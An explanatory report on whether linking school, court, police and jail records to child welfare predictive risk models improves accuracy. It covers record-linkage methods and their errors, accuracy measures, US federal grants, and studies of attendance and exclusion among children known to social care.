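# Linking school, court and police records to child welfare risk models: what accuracy is gained and what privacy is lost

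## Child welfare risk scores and the records they draw on

Child protection agencies are public bodies that take reports of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and in the most serious cases ask a court to remove a child from home. Since the mid-2010s, some of these agencies have used predictive risk models, which are statistical tools that use past records to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a child's removal. The models use administrative records, which agencies create in their ordinary work and not for research. In a simple example from the Children and Family Research Center at the University of Illinois, a model might rate a child under three, with fewer than two siblings and a mother with a substance abuse problem, as more likely than other children to come to harm.

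Most of these models use the child protection agency's own files. Some also use records from schools, courts, police and jails, whose staff collected them for other reasons, often about people who had never dealt with child protection. Using a record for a purpose other than its original one is called secondary use. People disagree about how much accuracy the outside records add and how much privacy families lose when agencies use them.

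### From hotline call to placement

Suppose a teacher in a US school calls the state's child abuse hotline because a nine-year-old has missed three weeks of class and comes in hungry. The call is a referral, a report to a child protection agency that a child may be abused or neglected. Hotline staff then decide whether to "screen in" the referral for a response. They screen out calls that contain no allegation of abuse or neglect, give too little information to act on, or belong with another agency.

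Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the federal statistics, puts the national total at an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024. Agencies screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017. (A lower total, 4,087,496, appears in CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026), a factsheet from the Child Welfare League of America. It probably leaves out the federal estimate for states that do not count the calls they reject.)

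A screened-in referral leads to either an investigation or an alternative response. In an investigation, a caseworker gathers evidence and decides whether it substantiates the allegation. In an alternative response, the agency assesses the family and offers services if the parent agrees, but does not decide whether maltreatment took place. Of the children who received either response in 2024, agencies classed 532,228 (15.8%) as victims. The finding was "unsubstantiated" for 56.2% of the children. Neglect was by far the most common form of maltreatment among the victims, at 65.4% in CWLA's figures, compared with 15.7% for physical abuse. If the caseworker judges the child unsafe at home, the agency can seek a placement, which means removal into foster care or other out-of-home care. A judge must normally approve this before the removal or, in an emergency, soon after it.

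Agencies can use a risk score at several of these steps. At the hotline, software can pull the files on the people named in the call and show the screener a score next to the allegation. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has done this since 2016, using a score from 1 to 20 based partly on court records, according to StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* Idaho's health department planned to launch a pilot in January 2026 with separate modules for intake, supervising open cases and mapping family relationships.

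During an investigation, the score usually goes to a supervisor, who can give the case a second look. Jason Baron, a Duke University economist, ran a randomised trial of such a tool in Northampton, Pennsylvania. He told StateScoop that it prompts staff to pay attention to a family but does not direct them to remove a child. A high score there means the child is very likely to be removed within about two years.

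Schools and police already give child welfare agencies information by making referrals, even where no databases are linked. Professionals made over 70% of screened-in referrals in 2023, and law enforcement and school staff accounted for more than half of those, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. When a teacher phones about a child's absences, those absences are already in the child protection file. A linked attendance record would add the absences that nobody phoned about, so its value to a model is the information it adds beyond those calls.

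### How a model learns from past cases

A developer builds a model from several years of old referrals. Records on thousands or hundreds of thousands of cases are often enough to begin, according to *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a briefing from the Foundation for Research on Equal Opportunity (FREOPP), a think tank that favours these tools. For each referral, the developer reconstructs the predictors, which are the facts the agency could have known on the day of the call: the child's age, earlier referrals, past placements, and any outside records it has joined to the file. The developer then marks whether the target outcome, the recorded event the model is trained to predict, occurred within a fixed period after the call, say two years.

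An algorithm searches for the combination of predictors that best separates cases with the outcome from those without. The developer tests the resulting formula on old referrals held back from training, and the agency then applies the same formula to new calls. The cut-off at the day of the call keeps out records that would not be available when a new call is scored. If the predictors include a court record created by the removal itself, the model will appear very accurate in testing but do much worse at the hotline, where that record does not yet exist.

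Choosing what a model should predict is difficult because the outcomes people most want to prevent, deaths and serious injuries, are rare. Developers need an event that happens often enough to measure reliably. FREOPP notes that in practice this means outcomes such as future maltreatment findings, repeat reports or entry to foster care. The FAQ advises using deaths and serious injuries to check a model trained to predict something else.

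The usual targets are proxies for maltreatment. A placement is a decision by a caseworker and a judge, and a repeat report shows that someone contacted the hotline again. Even a substantiated finding is an unreliable guide. Child Welfare Monitor cites research in which a hotline report predicted later reports and developmental outcomes almost as well as a substantiated one did. Maine recorded 15.4 victims per 1,000 children in 2024 and New Jersey 1.2, a gap that differences in parents' behavior could hardly explain. Vermont logged 169.1 referrals per 1,000 children and Hawaii 19.2, partly because Vermont's hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency.

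Targets also change over time. Texas recently narrowed its legal definition of neglect, and New York raised the standard of evidence for substantiating an allegation. A model trained on findings from before those changes would predict decisions made under the old rules. Abuse that nobody reports is not counted as an outcome, and where some families are watched more closely than others, the target can carry that bias into the score.

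### Accuracy, in 1,000 children

Four measures recur in this field, and a made-up example shows how they relate. In the example, 1,000 children are referred, and 100 of them enter foster care within two years. A model flags the 200 children with the highest scores.

| | Placed within two years | Not placed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
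| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the population that experiences the target outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of flagged children who go on to have the outcome, here 60 of 200, or 30%. Flagging fewer children usually raises precision and lowers sensitivity.

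The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the model ranks a random child who has the outcome above a random child who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not depend on the cutoff score the agency chooses. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 possible pairs of a placed and an unplaced child. If the model gives the placed child the higher score in 72,000 of those pairs, its AUC is 0.80.

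A model with an AUC of 0.80 can produce the results in the table, where 140 of the flagged children, or seven in ten, never enter care. Some of them were perhaps in danger and got help in time, while others were never in danger. The table counts only placements, so it cannot be used to tell these two groups apart.

Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose the same model, with the same rates of hits and false alarms, scores 1,000 children of whom only 10 will enter care. It flags 6 of the 10 and about 154 of the other 990, so precision falls from 30% to under 4%, although the AUC is unchanged. The model would therefore be much less precise if it scored every child in a school district than if it scored only children someone has already called about.

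### Whose record, and from which office

"School and justice data" covers many kinds of documents, some about the child and others about an adult in the child's household.

| Source | About the child | About an adult in the household |
| --- | --- | --- |
| School | Attendance, suspensions, exclusions | Rarely anything, except a young parent's own school years |
| Family court | Custody disputes, child protection hearings | Divorce, custody disputes, protection orders |
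| Juvenile court | Delinquency cases and, in some places, truancy | A parent's own cases as a minor |
| Criminal court | Charges, for the few minors tried as adults | Charges, convictions, sentences |
| Police | Reports as victim, witness or suspect; arrests | The same, plus calls to the home address |
| Jail | Seldom, since minors usually go to juvenile detention | Booking and release dates |
| Probation | Juvenile supervision and breaches | Adult supervision and breaches |

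Discipline records are school records of suspensions, exclusions and the conduct that led to them. Justice records are police, court, probation and jail records about the child or an adult in the household. In many US states, one juvenile court hears both delinquency and child protection cases, so a "juvenile court record" may mean that a child broke the law or that a parent neglected the child.

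These records also differ in what they establish. A conviction means that a court found someone guilty or accepted a plea. A jail booking often comes before any finding of guilt, and a police report may contain only a suspicion. A police report of domestic violence also names the victim, so a model that only counts police contacts would treat the victim and the attacker alike. An adult's record affects a child's score only if someone has decided that the two belong to the same household. If an old file still lists a mother's former boyfriend at her address, his jail booking can raise the score of a child he no longer lives with.

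Some agencies add outside sources to their risk models, while others deliberately use only child welfare data, as the think tank FREOPP acknowledges. FREOPP itself leans toward including outside sources. Its *Recognize* (2026) lists "cross-system indicators" from education and law enforcement among the patterns that agencies can miss without modern tools.

### The federal push in the United States

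The choice has become more pressing because the US government now wants many more agencies to use these models. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order urging states to adopt technology such as predictive analytics in child welfare. The main agency involved is the Administration for Children and Families (ACF), the part of the Department of Health and Human Services that oversees federal child welfare funding. In December ACF held a roundtable with representatives of 21 state and local agencies. StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using such models.

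Most US agencies still assess risk with manual tools, in which a worker answers a fixed list of weighted questions. In its issue brief *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (March 5, 2026), ACF argued that these tools are slow, prone to error and have "minimal predictive accuracy". It argued that automated models are faster, less prone to error and more accurate, and that they rely on information already in case management systems. ACF proposed using them well beyond the hotline, including to monitor families whose children remain at home, assign staff and match children with foster carers. It was more guarded about results, writing that trials and quasi-experimental studies show the tools have the "potential" to improve safety and reduce disparities.

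A risk model that uses only an agency's existing case files is easier to adopt, because the agency needs no new agreement with a school district or a sheriff. FREOPP gives the usual answer to privacy concerns, which is that most models rely on information agencies already have, under safeguards that already apply. This answer applies much less to models that also use records from outside the agency.

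ACF (2026) announced $6 million in grants on May 28. (Its press release dates the roundtable to December 2024 and the brief to March 2025, both a year too early.) The call for applications, ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), offered ten awards of $400,000 to $600,000 for three-year projects, open only to state, territorial and tribal agencies. Its limits on data were looser. In the background section, ACF described methods that use data already in child welfare information systems, but in the list of required activities it expected recipients to work on integrating those systems with "other relevant data", which the programme description does not define. School records, justice records and Medicaid claims would all fit that phrase. Applicants had to explain how they would protect confidential information and dispose of it when the project ends, and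 how they would recalibrate the model, set risk thresholds and allow staff to override it.

StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* reports that in August ACF chose ten recipients from 21 applications, awarding each roughly $600,000. They are Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some will use models to sort hotline calls, while others will work on foster placements or on cutting caseworkers' paperwork. Alex Adams, the head of ACF, told StateScoop that all the projects "focus on decision support, not decision making". Adams also pointed out that states need not wait for another round of grants, because the federal government already matches half of certain state spending on such tools. Because that match is open-ended, it could matter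 more in the long run than the $6 million in grants.

The first announcements from grant recipients give little detail about data. Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026) describes a planned platform called TRACK, built and maintained by state staff, that will use "data from multiple sources" to identify children at risk before a crisis. The announcement names no school or justice source, and neither does Indiana Department of Child Services' *DCS to receive grant from ACF* (2026). According to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026), Indiana's project is an algorithm for matching foster children with families, so it will not score hotline calls.

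North Carolina already has some of the data links a wider model would need. Its new $65 million case management system, PATH NC, can share data with Medicaid and the state's schools department, according to Charlotte Stories' *North Carolina Launches PATH NC to Modernize Child Welfare Across Our State*. The UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 280 (2025-2026)* describes a version of a state bill that would set up a pilot to sort children into risk tiers after someone reports them. A grant of $600,000 over three years would not pay for a system like PATH NC, so states that have already built such links will probably be the first to add outside records to these models.

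## How separate agencies' records are matched to one child

A connection like the one between North Carolina's case management system and its schools department is of little use until software can match each school record to the right child. Record linkage means identifying which records in different databases belong to the same person and joining them. This would be easy if every agency used the same number for the same child, but few do, so most linkage depends on names, birth dates and addresses. Staff sometimes mistype these details, and names and addresses can change.

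### Matching on a shared number

Exact matching joins two records that carry the same identifier. English state schools give each pupil a unique pupil number. The yearly return on children supported by council social workers has fields for both this number and the council's own ID for the child, according to the Department for Education's *Children in need census 2026 to 2027 guide V1.3*. A council can therefore join its social care and school files without comparing names. Devon County Council told a researcher that it links its education and social care data (*Data linkage Children's Services*).

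Matching by ID number fails when the number is missing or wrong, and it cannot link records from an agency that never collected the number. A police officer taking a statement, for example, has no reason to ask for a pupil number. In the United States, the Social Security number could in principle link agencies' records, but many schools do not collect it and hotline callers rarely know the child's.

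Missing identifiers are still a problem in England. The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a national survey of councils published in July, reported that unique identifiers were collected inconsistently. It asked councils whether all their children's case files held both the NHS number, which identifies a patient, and the property reference number, which identifies an address. The survey treated barriers to sharing with outside partners separately from barriers between a council's own departments, because a council can struggle to link even its own files. It also asked about agreements with partners outside the council's area, which matter when a family moves.

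The Children's Commissioner's *Connecting the dots* cites research in which fewer than half of English councils reported linking data on all the children in their area. The Commissioner wants every agency to use the NHS number, and Lucas (2026) reported in *DfE to test integrating NHS numbers into school systems* that ministers are preparing to test it in schools' systems. *Improving multi agency information sharing*, a Department for Education report, says Swindon and Liverpool already use the number this way. The report nonetheless prioritised better data standards and compatible systems over a common number, which seems right because a common number can't help match records where staff left the field blank.

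### Matching on names and dates

When agencies share no ID number for a child, the simplest way to match records is a fixed rule, such as joining two records if the surname, birth date and postcode all agree. One wrong letter in a surname then prevents a match. Downs, Ford and colleagues (2019), in *An approach to linking education, social care and electronic health records*, note that government departments commonly use strict rules of this kind, which are easy to run but can miss many true matches.

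Probabilistic matching is more forgiving, because it counts evidence for and against a match. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter, statisticians at Canada's national statistics office, set out the standard version in 1969. It needs two probabilities for each field:

- *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. Typing errors and real changes, such as a new surname, keep it below 1.
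- *u* is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people.

If the two records agree on the field, the software adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score. If they disagree, it adds log₂((1−m)/(1−u)), which is normally negative. Each extra point doubles the odds that the two records belong to one person.

A hotline record and a school record might agree on birth date and sex but not on surname. The probabilities below are made up but plausible. Children under 18 have about 6,570 possible birth dates, so roughly one in 6,570 pairs of unrelated children share a birth date.

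| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 0.95 | 1/6,570 | Agrees | log₂(0.95 × 6,570) = +12.6 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 0.5 | Agrees | log₂(0.99/0.5) = +1.0 |
| Surname | 0.90 | 0.001 | Disagrees | log₂(0.10/0.999) = −3.3 |
| Total | | | | +10.3 |

A score of 10.3 multiplies the odds of a match by more than 1,200. If the school database holds 100,000 children, the odds that any one record is the right one start at about 1 in 100,000, so the score raises them to only about 1 in 80. A simple count also shows that a match is unlikely, since about 15 children in the database share the birth date by chance, and seven or eight of them are also the same sex. If the surname had also agreed, it would have added 9.8 points instead of subtracting 3.3, and the odds would have been about 110 to 1 in favor of a match.

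The two records could still belong to the same child, if the mother has remarried and the school uses the new surname. Suppose the first names also agree, and only one child in 200 has that name. The odds of a match then rise to a little better than 2 to 1, which is too uncertain to accept or reject the match automatically. Fellegi and Sunter's method therefore uses two cut-offs. Software joins the pairs above the upper one and rejects those below the lower one, and a person reviews the pairs in between.

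Adding the weights together assumes that, when two records belong to different children, agreement on one field does not make agreement on another more likely. This is often false within families. Same-sex twins share a birth date, a surname, an address and usually a school, so their records can score almost as high as two records of the same child.

### From the child to the adults in the home

Most justice records concern adults, so software must first link the child to a parent or another household member and then find that adult in the police, court or jail database, usually by name and birth date. A mistake in either step puts the wrong history in the child's file.

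Birth registrations are the strongest evidence of who a child's parents are, but some name no father and others are held in another state or country. In South Australia, for example, children born elsewhere have no local birth record to link (Abdul Rahim, Pilkington and colleagues, 2023, *Child protection contact among children of culturally and linguistically diverse backgrounds*). Birth registrations also do not show who lives with the child now. To find out, agencies use the household members listed in old child protection cases, the contacts a parent gave the school, benefit claims and shared addresses, all of which go out of date.

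Records are harder to match when a person's name differs between agencies. A mother may appear under her birth name in a juvenile court file, her first husband's name in a jail record and her second husband's name at the school. Her children may have different surnames from her and from each other. Some families use two surnames, and one clerk may enter both while another enters only the last. Police databases often hold aliases, which help to find a person who uses several names but also raise the chance of matching the wrong person.

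Addresses are weak evidence of family ties. If a database drops apartment numbers, everyone in a building appears to live together, and a family shelter can look like a single household. A property reference number distinguishes flats in the same block, but it doesn't show whether a man who gave that address to police in March still lived there in June.

Blended families are harder still, because no single list of adults is correct. A child who spends half the week with each parent has two households, perhaps with a stepparent in each. Two half-siblings in one home may have different fathers, so one father's arrest belongs only in his own child's family history. A well-designed system records each adult's relationship to the child and the dates it began and ended. Many old files record neither, so a program that relies on them may keep adding adults to a child's record without removing any.

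### Strangers' arrests and missing histories

A false match joins the records of two different people. If a father shares a name and birth date with a man who has an assault charge, the charge can enter the child's file and raise the child's risk score. A hotline worker who reads the file may then believe the father was charged. The other man also loses privacy, because an agency with no reason to see his record now has access to it.

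A missed match leaves one person's records unlinked. For example, a family with three earlier referrals might move to a new county, where the mother gives a new surname. The software doesn't find the referrals, so the family appears to have no history and the child's risk score comes out too low. Hotline staff have no reason to suspect an error, because most families have no history.

Raising the cut-off for linking two records reduces false matches but increases missed ones. The right cut-off depends on how the linked record will be used. A lower one may be acceptable if a caseworker confirms the person's identity before reading further, but much less so if the record is used directly to calculate a risk score.

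Missed matches are also hard to count. Downs and colleagues give the example of a patient who does not appear in a death registry. The patient may be alive, or the software may have missed the entry. Jail records have the same problem. A model normally treats "no booking found" as "never booked", which is most often wrong for people whose names and dates the agencies recorded badly.

### What two real linkages missed and got wrong

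Downs and colleagues tried to find 35,509 patients in England's National Pupil Database. The patients were aged 4 to 17 and had used the services of South London and Maudsley, an NHS mental health trust, between 2007 and 2013. The pupil database held about 15 million records and shared no identifier with the health service, so Department for Education staff compared names, birth dates and postcodes. They worked in four stages, each covering patients the earlier stages had not matched.

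| Stage | What had to agree | Share of patients matched |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Names, birth date and postcode | 60.2% |
| 2 | Birth date, postcode and the first two letters of names | 4.2% |
| 3 | Names, birth date and most of the postcode | 1.2% |
| 4 | Names, postcode and a nearly correct birth date | 16.9% |
| All | | 82.5% |

In stage 4, staff accepted birth dates that were a day, a month or a year out, or that had the day and month swapped. A fifth of all the matches came from this stage, so errors in birth dates were evidently common. Before the matching began, the researchers had also found that clinicians sometimes typed the appointment date into the birth date field. Stage 2 risked matching two different children, and would have treated twins called Daniel and David as the same child. Staff checked the matches from the later stages by hand, but the researchers could not measure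 how many false ones remained.

Whether staff could match a patient depended most on the patient's address, so the 6,231 patients without a match were not a random sample. Schools update pupils' addresses each January, and the researchers ranked each patient's postcodes by how likely they were to be current at that time. Staff failed to match 10% of patients with a postcode in the best group and 51% of those in the worst group. Families who move often are the most likely to be in the worst group.

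Match rates also varied by age and ethnicity. Staff failed to match 30% of patients who first came to the service at 16 to 18, compared with 10% of those who came at 7 to 11. The figure was 24% for Asian patients and 17% for white patients, and a gap remained after the researchers adjusted for age, address and other differences. They suggest that agencies more often misspell names and record wrong birth dates for people from ethnic minorities. Patients with a diagnosed disorder were slightly easier to match, perhaps because they saw clinicians more often, which gave staff more chances to correct their details. If the same holds in child protection, the families with the most past contact will have the most complete linked files.

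Some of the unmatched patients had no record to find. Up to 10% of the sample may have been at private schools or taught at home, and some older patients had left school, so the true rate of missed matches was below 17.5%.

The researchers then tested whether the gaps in matching distorted a finding. Patients with a diagnosed disorder had about 13% higher odds of missing more than a fifth of school, and this estimate barely changed when the researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of patients who were hard to match. That is reassuring for research on groups, but weighting only corrects averages, so it doesn't help an individual child whose record the software missed.

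The best figure for false matches comes from South Australia. Abdul Rahim and colleagues used child protection, birth, health and school records on 76,563 children, which an independent agency, SA NT DataLink, had linked. They report an estimated false-match rate of 0.4%, or about 400 wrong links in every 100,000.

Four hundred wrong links may be tolerable in a study of a whole population, where a few stray records hardly change the results, but they are more serious when each link can affect a family. One child's score may also depend on many links, say ten, if the software searches several agencies' records for the child, both parents and a stepparent. If each link had a 0.4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 4% of such files would contain at least one stranger's record.

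The rate of false matches could well be higher for jail or police records. Nearly every child in the South Australian study had a birth record and a school record to find, but most parents have never been in jail, so any booking the software finds for them belongs to somebody else.

### Warehouse, index or research dataset

Where an agency keeps the linked records affects how far an error can travel, and also what a risk model can do with them.

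A standing data warehouse holds copies of many agencies' records, refreshes them regularly and gives each person one master number. Allegheny County's hotline score depends on such a warehouse. The matching is already done when a call comes in, so the software can assemble a family's history in seconds and turn it into detailed predictors, such as the number of days since a parent's last jail booking. But every family in the warehouse has a linked file, including families nobody has ever reported. A false match can also remain for years and affect every later score, and correcting the original record does not help until the warehouse copies the change.

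An index lists which agencies know a child and perhaps whom to call, but it contains no case notes. England's Child Protection Information Sharing service is close to an index. It alerts NHS staff in places such as emergency departments when a child who visits has a child protection plan or is in council care, and it notifies social workers of the visit. *Improving multi agency information sharing* describes plans to expand the service in phases. Staff using an index usually discover a false match when they talk to each other and realize they mean different children. An index adds little to a risk model, however, because it can show that a youth justice team knows the child but not why.

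Even a brief record of which services a child uses can be sensitive. ContactPoint, a national index of children in England, listed the services involved with each child but no case details. It opened in 2009, and a new government closed it in 2010 after objections about privacy.

A de-identified research dataset contains detailed records but no names. In the South London project, the trust sent the Department for Education only names, birth dates, postcodes and a code for each patient. The department found the matching pupils, removed the names and returned a table that paired each patient's code with a code for the pupil. Researchers could then join mental health and attendance records without seeing whose they were. In South Australia, DataLink matched the records, and researchers also received de-identified data.

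Researchers who are not allowed to see names usually cannot check who is missing from the linked data. The South London project relaxed this restriction so that approved NHS researchers could compare matched and unmatched patients. Without that step, the figures on age, ethnicity and address would not exist. Downs and colleagues also object to the common practice of destroying a linked dataset after one study. They argue that nobody can then recheck the results, and that repeating the linkage exposes people's names again.

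### Training a model and scoring a call

A developer can train a model on a research dataset that identifies each child by an arbitrary code instead of a name. Each row must contain the predictors and the later outcome for the same child, but names don't improve the predictions. De-identified rows still need protection because an unusual combination of dates and events can identify a family.

Scoring a live call, unlike building the model, requires identifying a particular child. The software must search for that child's records by name, birth date or another identifier, then return the score to the worker handling the call. An agency can hide names from the scoring program or encrypt them during the search, but some part of the system must still link the records to the child. Building a model on de-identified data therefore gives no assurance of privacy once the agency starts using it.

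Matching may also be worse at the hotline than in training. Researchers can spend weeks on one linkage and check doubtful pairs by hand, while a screener may have a few minutes, a first name, a guess at the child's age and an address the family has just left. In South London, the stage that needed no manual checking found only 60% of the patients. An agency that tests its model on carefully linked records and then runs it on quick automatic matches will probably get less accuracy than it measured in the test.

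## What attendance and discipline records reveal about a child's risk

After software matches a school file to the right child, a developer has to turn the file into numbers. An attendance register is a list of marks, one for each day or, in British schools, one for each morning and afternoon session. How the developer summarizes the list determines which patterns a model can detect.

### From a register to a predictor

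The simplest predictor is the percentage of sessions a child missed out of those the child could have attended, since a pupil who joined in March had fewer to miss. Education officials often reduce this percentage to whether a pupil is persistently absent. England sets the threshold at 10% of sessions, while Wales used 20% when John, Friedmann and colleagues (2022) studied its pupils in *Association of school absence and exclusion with recorded neurodevelopmental disorders, mental disorders*.

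A yearly absence rate can hide a crisis. Suppose a nine-year-old with perfect attendance suddenly misses three weeks of school. Those 15 days are about 8% of a 180-day school year, which is below the 10% threshold, but they are half of the school days in the latest six weeks. A developer can detect this change by subtracting the child's usual absence rate from the recent one, but the calculation requires dated records. The Welsh schools in John and colleagues' data reported only one total per pupil per year, so nobody could use them to calculate a sudden change.

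| Predictor | How a developer calculates it | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of sessions missed | Missed sessions divided by possible sessions | Asthma, a stay in hospital |
| Sudden change | Recent absence rate minus the child's usual rate | Flu, a death in the family |
| Unexplained absence | Sessions missed without a reason the school accepts | A parent who forgot to phone |
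| School moves | Number of schools in the past two years | Eviction, a parent's new job |
| Days suspended | Total over the past year | A disability nobody has diagnosed, a strict head teacher |
| Reason for suspension | Separate counts for violence, disruption and so on | Staff who describe the same conduct differently |

School moves are hard to count accurately. Borhani, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Preventing Interactions with the Juvenile Justice System*, built a risk model for the public schools in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. They found that students who left the district and later came back sometimes got a new ID number. This splits a student's history between two records, so a child who has moved many times may appear to be new to the district.

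Discipline records have gaps too. Schools sometimes send a child home without recording a suspension. WISERD's *From exclusion to inclusion*, an account of research on schools across the UK, describes informal practices of this kind and argues that exclusion is a bigger problem than official records suggest. (In Britain, "exclusion" covers both a suspension for a fixed period and permanent removal from a school.)

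### Daily records on children nobody has reported

School staff add to a child's record nearly every weekday during term, while a child protection file grows only when somebody calls the hotline or a caseworker takes action. Milwaukee's attendance files held about 127 million daily entries for some 180,000 student IDs, an average of roughly 700 days per ID.

Schools also have records on nearly every school-age child, while child protection agencies have records on only a small minority. This matters most when a family is reported for the first time, because the agency's own file is empty and the school's may go back years. An agency could also search school records for children nobody has reported, but its model would be much less precise because the base rate would be so low.

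### Absence and exclusion among children in care

Studies that link school and social care records for whole countries consistently find that children known to social workers have more trouble at school. *Educational and health outcomes of schoolchildren in local authority care in Scotland* (Fleming, McLay and colleagues, 2021) joined nine national databases covering 715,111 pupils who attended Scottish schools between 2009 and 2012. Of these, 13,898 (1.9%) were in care at some point. They missed school at 1.27 times the rate of their peers, and schools excluded them at 4.09 times the rate.

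Those ratios are adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, the deprivation of the area where the child was born, and facts about the birth such as the mother's age and whether she smoked. The raw ratios were 1.82 for absence and 9.08 for exclusion, so the adjustment removed more than 60% of the excess over 1 in both. A model that already includes a child's age and some measure of poverty has part of this information before it gets any school data.

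The absence ratio also depends heavily on age. It was 1.60 for pupils over 14 but 0.94 for those under 11, so younger children in care missed slightly less school than their peers. This suggests that attendance would be of little use for identifying at-risk children in primary school.

The bigger problem for prediction is timing. Fleming and colleagues took each child's care status from one school year and counted absences and exclusions in the next, so their results describe children after care begins. A risk model has to use records from before a removal. Care can itself disrupt schooling, for example when a child moves to a foster home across town and has to change schools.

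However, the Scottish data do not suggest that removal generally makes attendance worse. In Scotland, children can be in care while living with their parents under a social worker's supervision, and at least 5,137 of the 13,898 children were. Children living away from home had about a third as many absences (a ratio of 0.35) and about two-thirds as many exclusions (0.63) as those who stayed. Fleming and colleagues read this as a sign that care away from home protects children's education. But the children social workers remove may differ from those they leave at home, and the researchers couldn't rule this out because they had no data on earlier maltreatment or on parents' addictions and criminal records. A developer can learn little from the 1.27 figure about how much school a child misses before a placement.

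Exclusion from school can be far more common among children in care and still be a poor way to identify them, because so few children are in care. Among Scottish children born in the poorest fifth of areas, schools excluded 22.1% of those in care and 6.2% of the rest. Only about 4% of the children in that fifth were in care, so by a rough calculation seven out of eight excluded pupils were not. In the richest fifth, the rates were 18.7% and 1.1%, a much larger ratio, but care was so rare there that about 19 in 20 excluded pupils were not in care.

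In *School Suspensions*, Hodges linked four years of records on pupils aged 5 to 15 because Wales had stopped collecting separate suspension figures for children with social workers. Fewer than 3% of pupils were receiving care and support from their council, a group that includes many children living at home. These pupils were five times more likely than their peers to be suspended during the year, after controlling for pupil characteristics, type of school and special needs provision. The analysis also covered children who had received support in the past, so it has the same timing problem as the Scottish analysis.

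### Children who drop off the register

A child who isn't enrolled in any school has no recorded absences, so a program that only counts missed sessions will treat that child the same as a pupil with perfect attendance.

*Evaluation of non-enrolment of children in all English state schools* followed 1,059,781 pupils who were 11 in 2011 or 2012 to find gaps in their state school enrollment between the ages of 12 and 16 (Jay, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues, 2022).

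| Social care history | Share with at least one gap |
| --- | --- |
| None | 3.8% |
| Child in need (receiving social work support) | 8.1% |
| Child protection plan | 9.4% |
| In care | 10.4% |

The difference was larger in the last two years of compulsory secondary school, when the odds of being off the rolls were 4.76 times as high for pupils who had been in care as for those with no social care history. Jay and colleagues raise the possibility that some of these gaps in enrolment result from "off-rolling", in which a school illegally removes a pupil without a formal exclusion. Others have harmless causes, such as a move abroad or to a private school. Rates also varied considerably between local authorities, which suggests that they depend on local practice as well as on families.

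A developer could make a gap in enrollment a separate predictor, which seems better than treating it as a zero. The gap would still not show where the child went.

Attendance records can also miss risk to children who are officially exempt from school. An 11-year-old disabled child in South Korea died after abuse in August 2026, a few months after officials excused the child from compulsory schooling. Reports of abuse went back to 2021, according to The Korea Times' *Korea overhauls child protection system after death of 11-year-old* (2026). Because an excused child is not counted as absent, a model that relied on absence would have found nothing unusual. The government has since said that education offices and local authorities will match their lists of exempted children, and that officials will visit those at high risk twice a year.

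### Illness, and children too young for school

Most children who miss a lot of school are probably not in danger at home. John and colleagues linked school and health records for 414,637 Welsh pupils aged 7 to 16 over four school years. They found that 28.5% missed over 10% of sessions in at least one year. An agency that treated that much absence as a warning sign would have to look into about 118,000 children in a country of three million people.

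Mental illness accounts for some of this absence. After adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, the odds of missing that much school were twice as high for pupils with ADHD or autism as for pupils with no recorded disorder or self-harm, and they were 5.5 times as high for pupils with bipolar disorder. The odds of exclusion ranged from 1.8 times as high for pupils with learning difficulties to 11 times as high for those with a record of drug misuse.

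Pupils often missed school years before they were diagnosed. Among pupils aged 10 and 11 who later had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or drug misuse, around 30% to 33% were already missing more than 10% of sessions, compared with about 12.5% of primary school pupils who never had a recorded disorder. John and colleagues suggest using absence and exclusion to decide whom to assess for mental health problems. That is sensible, but it complicates child protection, because one child might need a doctor while another with the same attendance record might need an investigation at home. A diagnosis also doesn't explain most absence, since only 17.4% of the absentee pupils had one while they were of school age.

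Babies face the gravest physical danger but have no school records. South Korea recorded 38 deaths from child abuse in 2025, and half of the victims were under a year old, according to *南韓去年2.3萬起兒虐！85%施虐者是父母 安置保護不到1成38童死於悲劇* (2026), a Taiwanese news report by SETN. For an infant, a school could at most provide an older sibling's attendance record or, if the parents are very young, their own school files.

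### Milwaukee's ranking of pupils

The Milwaukee model predicts trouble with the law, not maltreatment, but it is a useful test of what school records can predict. Milwaukee's schools already had a rule that used attendance, behavior and coursework to identify pupils who needed support. A child in eighth grade or below met the behavior criterion with one suspension in the past 90 days or one office referral for misconduct in the past 20 school days. The rule flagged about 22,000 pupils without ranking them, and the district could help only 5,000 a year.

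Borhani and colleagues joined the school files to the district attorney's records and calculated 98 predictors for each pupil, such as days absent in the past two years and the highest number of discipline incidents in any year. They used these to predict whether a case involving the pupil would reach the district attorney within three years. They trained the model on data up to a cut-off date, such as the end of 2009, and checked its scores against what happened over the next three years. A model that researchers tested in Pittsburgh's schools also combines school files with other agencies' records.

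Among the 1% of pupils with the highest scores, 30% went on to have such a case. Borhani and colleagues set this against 6% for the existing rule, but the two groups differ greatly in size. The comparison is fairer when the model flags more pupils:

| Method | Pupils flagged | Flagged pupils with a later case | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing rule | 22,000 | 1,310 | 6% |
| Model, same number of flags | 22,000 | About 1,910 | 9% |
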